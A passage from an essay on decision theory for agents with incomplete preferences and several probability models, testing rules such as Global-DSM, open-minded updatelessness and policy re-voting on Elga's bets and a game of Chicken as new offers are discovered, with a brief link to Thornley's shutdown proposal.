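A binding joint offer solves the problem, since q is then 1 and the pair is again worth $5 under every model. A penalty can work too. If the counterparty must pay the agent more than $5 whenever it fails to offer B, taking A and then B if it comes has a positive value under both models for any q. A single counterparty has little reason to agree to this, because it loses $5 by keeping its promise. Two counterparties might agree if one expects rain and the other expects dry weather, since each then expects to gain from its own bet. A broker could make each bet conditional on the other.

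### Memory in place of a forecast

An agent might consider what it has already turned down instead of predicting offers. DSM does this to some extent, as the earlier comparison with inertia showed. If an agent foresaw B and refused A, DSM makes it take B alone, although the 0.1 model would veto that. The agent avoids giving up a sure $5, but it loses the guarantee that its expected payoff is at least as good as the default's under every model.

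This use of memory also depends on a forecast. Refusing both bets was dominated only if some other plan was better under every model at the time. If the agent knew that q was above 1/2, taking A, and then B if it was offered, was such a plan. If q could have been anything from 0 to 1, no such plan existed, so DSM lets the agent refuse B after refusing A. Memory therefore helps an agent only in cases where a vote on policies would have passed.

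A rule based on hindsight would need no forecast. When B appears, the agent sees that it could have had both bets, whatever it expected earlier, and takes B because refusing would leave it $5 worse off than having both. Other people can exploit this rule. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely would like the agent to take B, which it would normally refuse, so they can offer A first, expecting a refusal, and then offer B. Under the 0.1 model, the agent's expected loss is $7.50 each time, or $75 if this happens on ten different days.

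This trick does not work against Thornley's rule, under which an agent never chooses something worse than what it has turned down. If the agent has refused only A, which is incomparable to having nothing, the rule permits it to refuse B too, but it then misses the $5.

### A rule for decision trees that grow

Petersen extends DSM to unforeseen offers with a rule called Global-DSM. In these cases, the agent makes what it thinks is its last choice and then discovers another. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* treats this differently from a chance event the agent had foreseen. In the earlier dollar example, keeping the dollar is dominated if the agent knows it can swap the dollar for bet A and then A for two dollars. If it has never thought of the second swap, it faces two separate problems, one after the other, and keeping the dollar is permissible in the first.

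Under Global-DSM, the agent adds the newly discovered choices to its old decision tree at the point it has reached. It may then pick any option that is acceptable among those still open, unless something else in the enlarged tree was strictly better. Petersen sums up the rule as "never pick something if you knew that you could've had something better before".

The rule excludes what the agent would have discovered on branches it didn't take. Counting those discoveries could leave the agent with no permitted option. For example, an agent that kept its dollar may learn too late that it could have had two. The dollar is now its only option, but a rule that compared it with the missed two dollars would forbid it.

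Petersen's results assume that the decision tree has no chance events. Most also assume that preferences are transitive, which unanimous preferences always are. Transitivity ensures that the agent always has a permitted option, as long as it can keep what it has. Suppose a new option beats its current holding, but an option it turned down earlier beats the new one. By transitivity, the rejected option also beats the current holding, so the agent wouldn't have chosen that holding.

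The results limit how much trammelling, the shrinking of the agent's options through repeated choice, can occur.

- If the new choices lead only to outcomes that were already in the tree, there is no trammelling. An agent that swapped its dollar for bet A, and then finds that it can swap back, may do either.
- If new outcomes appear, the agent may still choose freely among options that are incomparable to one another and that nothing in the tree beats.
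- If the outcomes fall into separate classes, with every pair in the same class comparable and no pair from different classes comparable, the agent keeps its freedom to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

Some trammelling can still happen. Suppose the agent swaps its dollar for bet A, and someone unexpectedly offers to take the bet and give nothing in return. Having nothing is incomparable to bet A, but it is worse than the dollar the agent gave up, so Global-DSM requires the agent to keep the bet. The agent would then seem to an observer to prefer bet A to nothing.

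Petersen uses outcomes with two features to illustrate the result about classes. Two outcomes are comparable only if they share the first feature, in which case the one with more of the second is better. The agent finds the best outcome in each class and may choose any of them. This fits Thornley's shutdown proposal fairly well, since the system in that proposal is meant to compare only futures with the same shutdown time.

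The result fits an agent with several models less well. Elga's four holdings do fall into three classes, with "both bets" and "no bet" in one, A alone in another and B alone in the third. But suppose a new offer adds $6 to bet A in both outcomes. The improved bet is better than no bet or plain A under every model, so it is comparable to each of them, yet they are still incomparable to each other. The holdings no longer divide into separate classes, and the result doesn't apply. A new offer can even remove all the agent's freedom at once. For example, a sure $20 beats both bets, either bet alone and no bet under every model.

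### Testing the rule on Elga's bets

Suppose the agent is offered bet A and does not know that bet B will follow. Taking A and refusing it are incomparable, so both are permitted. If the agent takes A and is then offered B, it may hold both bets or keep only A, because no option in the enlarged tree is better than either.

If the agent refuses A, it must choose between B alone and nothing when B appears. Having both bets would be better than having nothing under every model, but the agent could have had both only by taking A, and the rule ignores the options that would have become available after that choice. The enlarged tree contains A alone, B alone and nothing, and no two of these are comparable. Global-DSM therefore lets the agent refuse both bets and miss the sure $5. If the rule counted the option of having both, it would require the agent to take B alone, and the decoy trick would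 work.

A footnote in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses an agent that misses a better outcome because it doesn't know about a later choice. Petersen blames the agent's lack of awareness rather than its incomplete preferences, because an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake if it were indifferent at the first choice. The paper's discussion adds that the agent makes mistakes in the same kinds of situation whether or not its preferences are complete.

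That defense works for the agent that kept its dollar, but not for Elga's bets. An agent with a single probability of rain never refuses both bets, even if it didn't expect B, because at least one is worth taking whatever that probability is. So an agent that refuses both and misses the $5 does so because it has several models.

Petersen's post doesn't cover unforeseen choices in trees with chance events, although Petersen suspects that the main conclusions would still hold. It also doesn't give a complete theory of choice for unaware agents. Petersen notes that nobody has a satisfactory one, even for agents with complete preferences.

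### Commitments and discoveries

Global-DSM lets the agent choose again when something new appears. A resolute agent has a harder problem, because it has committed to a plan that may not cover its new situation. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers two ways it could respond. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This makes it consistent over time, but its plan may leave out something important or require something that turns out to be impossible. An open-minded agent works out what probabilities it should have had at the start if it had thought of the new possibility. It then follows the policy that would have been best given those probabilities, considering only policies consistent with what it has already done.

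Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each must drive straight (dare) or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice will dare whatever it does, so Alice commits to always daring.

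Alice doesn't consider that her opponent might be crazy, and dare whatever she does, until she sees the opponent dare. If c is the chance that the opponent is crazy, always daring is worth −10c, and swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1. Swerving is better if c is above 10%. If she puts c at 50%, keeping to her original plan of always daring is worth −5.

But a normal opponent can exploit an open-minded Alice by daring on purpose, which makes her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its new point of view. They also describe an agent that is open-minded except where that would let others exploit it, but they prefer the version that sometimes gets exploited. They were worried that early AI systems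 might rush into commitments to gain a bargaining advantage before thinking of everything relevant.

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) studies people who know that they may discover things they can't yet describe, as happened with new diseases such as COVID-19. They group all unknown outcomes together as "none of the above", and plan using estimates of how they will value whatever they discover. Any complete plan may stop being the best one once their awareness grows, so they are consistent only looking forward. At any moment they expect to follow their plan as far as they can describe it, but a discovery may make them change course. They can still think the old plan was right given what they knew when they made it.

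In Vierø's model, the available actions stay fixed and only the set of their possible consequences grows. The model would cover discovering that bet A has an unsuspected side effect, but not being offered a new bet.

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) allows the decision tree to grow in ways nobody could have modeled in advance. One example is Odysseus and the Sirens. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a longer one around it. They didn't know that sailors who heard the singing never left. The sorceress Circe adds this possibility to Odysseus's tree, then the option of blocking the crew's ears with wax, and finally the option of tying Odysseus to the mast so that he can listen safely.

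Hammond recommends that the agent revise its decision tree after each decision. The agent removes the branches it can no longer reach, adds any new possibilities it has thought of, and works out the best next move. Where the tree becomes too large to analyze, the agent cuts it off and estimates the value of the rest, as chess programs do. To illustrate the danger of not revising, Hammond describes a game in which the chess player Vladimir Kramnik planned a queen move several turns ahead, then played it without noticing that it allowed checkmate on the next move.

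Hammond's agent has a single probability distribution. An agent with several models that used his method would need a separate estimate for each model at every point where the tree is cut off. Under the 0.8 model, bet A alone has an expected value of −$5, so that model would favor taking A only if its estimate of what later offers add were more than $5. In the example with a known q, later offers added 10q dollars. If the agent has no idea what later offers will be worth, some of its models will assign them no value, and one of those models will veto A.

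Hammond also connects growing trees with an argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher that the loss of options should count against a decision that can't be reversed. The right to reverse a decision can change the result of a vote. Suppose the agent can pay $1 for the right to cancel bet A later. It takes A, then adds B if B is offered and cancels A if it isn't. This plan is worth 5q − 1 whatever the chance of rain, so it passes if q is above 20%. Without the right to cancel, the plan of taking A, and then B if it is offered, passes only if q is above 50%.

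### Voting again when a new kind of offer appears

An agent with several models could keep its policy until it meets a new kind of offer, and then hold another vote.

1. It extends each model to cover the new offer.
2. It takes the rest of its current policy as the default, and adds an instruction to decline the new offer.
3. It compares this default with the other policies that are still open to it.
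4. It changes policy only if every model prefers the change.

The default has to be the rest of the policy, not just what the agent currently holds, for the same reason that the agent made its plan the default earlier. Suppose the agent has taken A and expects B tomorrow, and today someone offers it a bet it has never considered, on snow in another city. If the new offer made the agent start again from its current holding, the 0.1 model would veto B. A counterparty that regretted promising B could cause that veto just by offering the agent a bet it hadn't considered.

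The guarantee from the additive proof still holds for these votes if the discovery doesn't change what each model implies about the older bets. Vierø describes reverse Bayesianism, a way of revising probabilities that often has this effect. When a new possibility is discovered, the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose the agent discovers that the bookmaker may cancel all bets and return the money, and every model gives this a 10% chance. The 0.8 model now gives rain a 72% chance and dry weather 18%. Every bet is worth 90% of what it was before, so every vote has the same result.

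But a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. Macé and colleagues note that philosophers have raised this objection to reverse Bayesianism. If the agent learns that its rainfall records came from a broken gauge, the ratio between its probabilities of rain and dry weather should change. Bets that looked good under every model may then look bad under all of them, and the guarantee has to start again from that point.

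Voting again also changes the game of Chicken. Suppose Alice has several models, her default is to keep daring, and her models put the chance of a crazy opponent anywhere from 5% to 50%. Always daring is then worth between −0.5 and −5, and swerving is worth −1. Because the models disagree, inertia keeps Alice on her plan, and a normal opponent gains nothing by making her consider crazy opponents. She risks a crash, though, and under the 50% model she does 4 units worse than if she had switched. If every model put the chance above 10%, she would switch, and a normal opponent could exploit her.

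If the agent didn't foresee B, voting again when B appears can't recover the $5 from Elga's bets, because the agent has already refused A and the 0.1 model vetoes taking B without A. When the agent expects no offers after the current one, voting on policies gives the same result as voting on that offer.

The agent can do better the next time someone offers it A, because it now knows that B may follow. Suppose each model starts as if it had a record of two earlier offers of A, and the models range from counting no B's after those offers to counting two. If B then follows A three times in a row, the lowest estimate of q is 3/5, which is above 1/2, so on the fourth occasion the agent can take A and plan to take B. After only two in a row, the lowest estimate is exactly 1/2, which isn't enough. The agent also has to believe that B will come as often after it accepts A as it did after it refused.

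Each new vote repeats the search through a very large number of policies, so the agent can't hold one for every small surprise. It also needs to decide what counts as a new kind of offer. Suppose it takes A and plans to take B, but the bet that arrives pays $14 if it rains instead of B's $15. A and the new bet together still guarantee at least $4. But if the policy mentions only B, it doesn't cover the new bet, and in another vote the 0.1 model will favor keeping A alone, so a one-dollar difference leaves the agent with a risky bet.

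The agent can avoid this by describing offers by what they pay. For example, its policy could be to take A and then accept any bet that brings the guaranteed total to at least $4. If such a bet comes with probability q, the policy is worth at least 4q − 5(1 − q) under the 0.8 model, which is positive when q is above 5/9. The agent doesn't need to have foreseen the particular bet, or even the event it is on, as long as it can check the payoffs when the offer arrives. It still needs a reason to believe that q is high enough.
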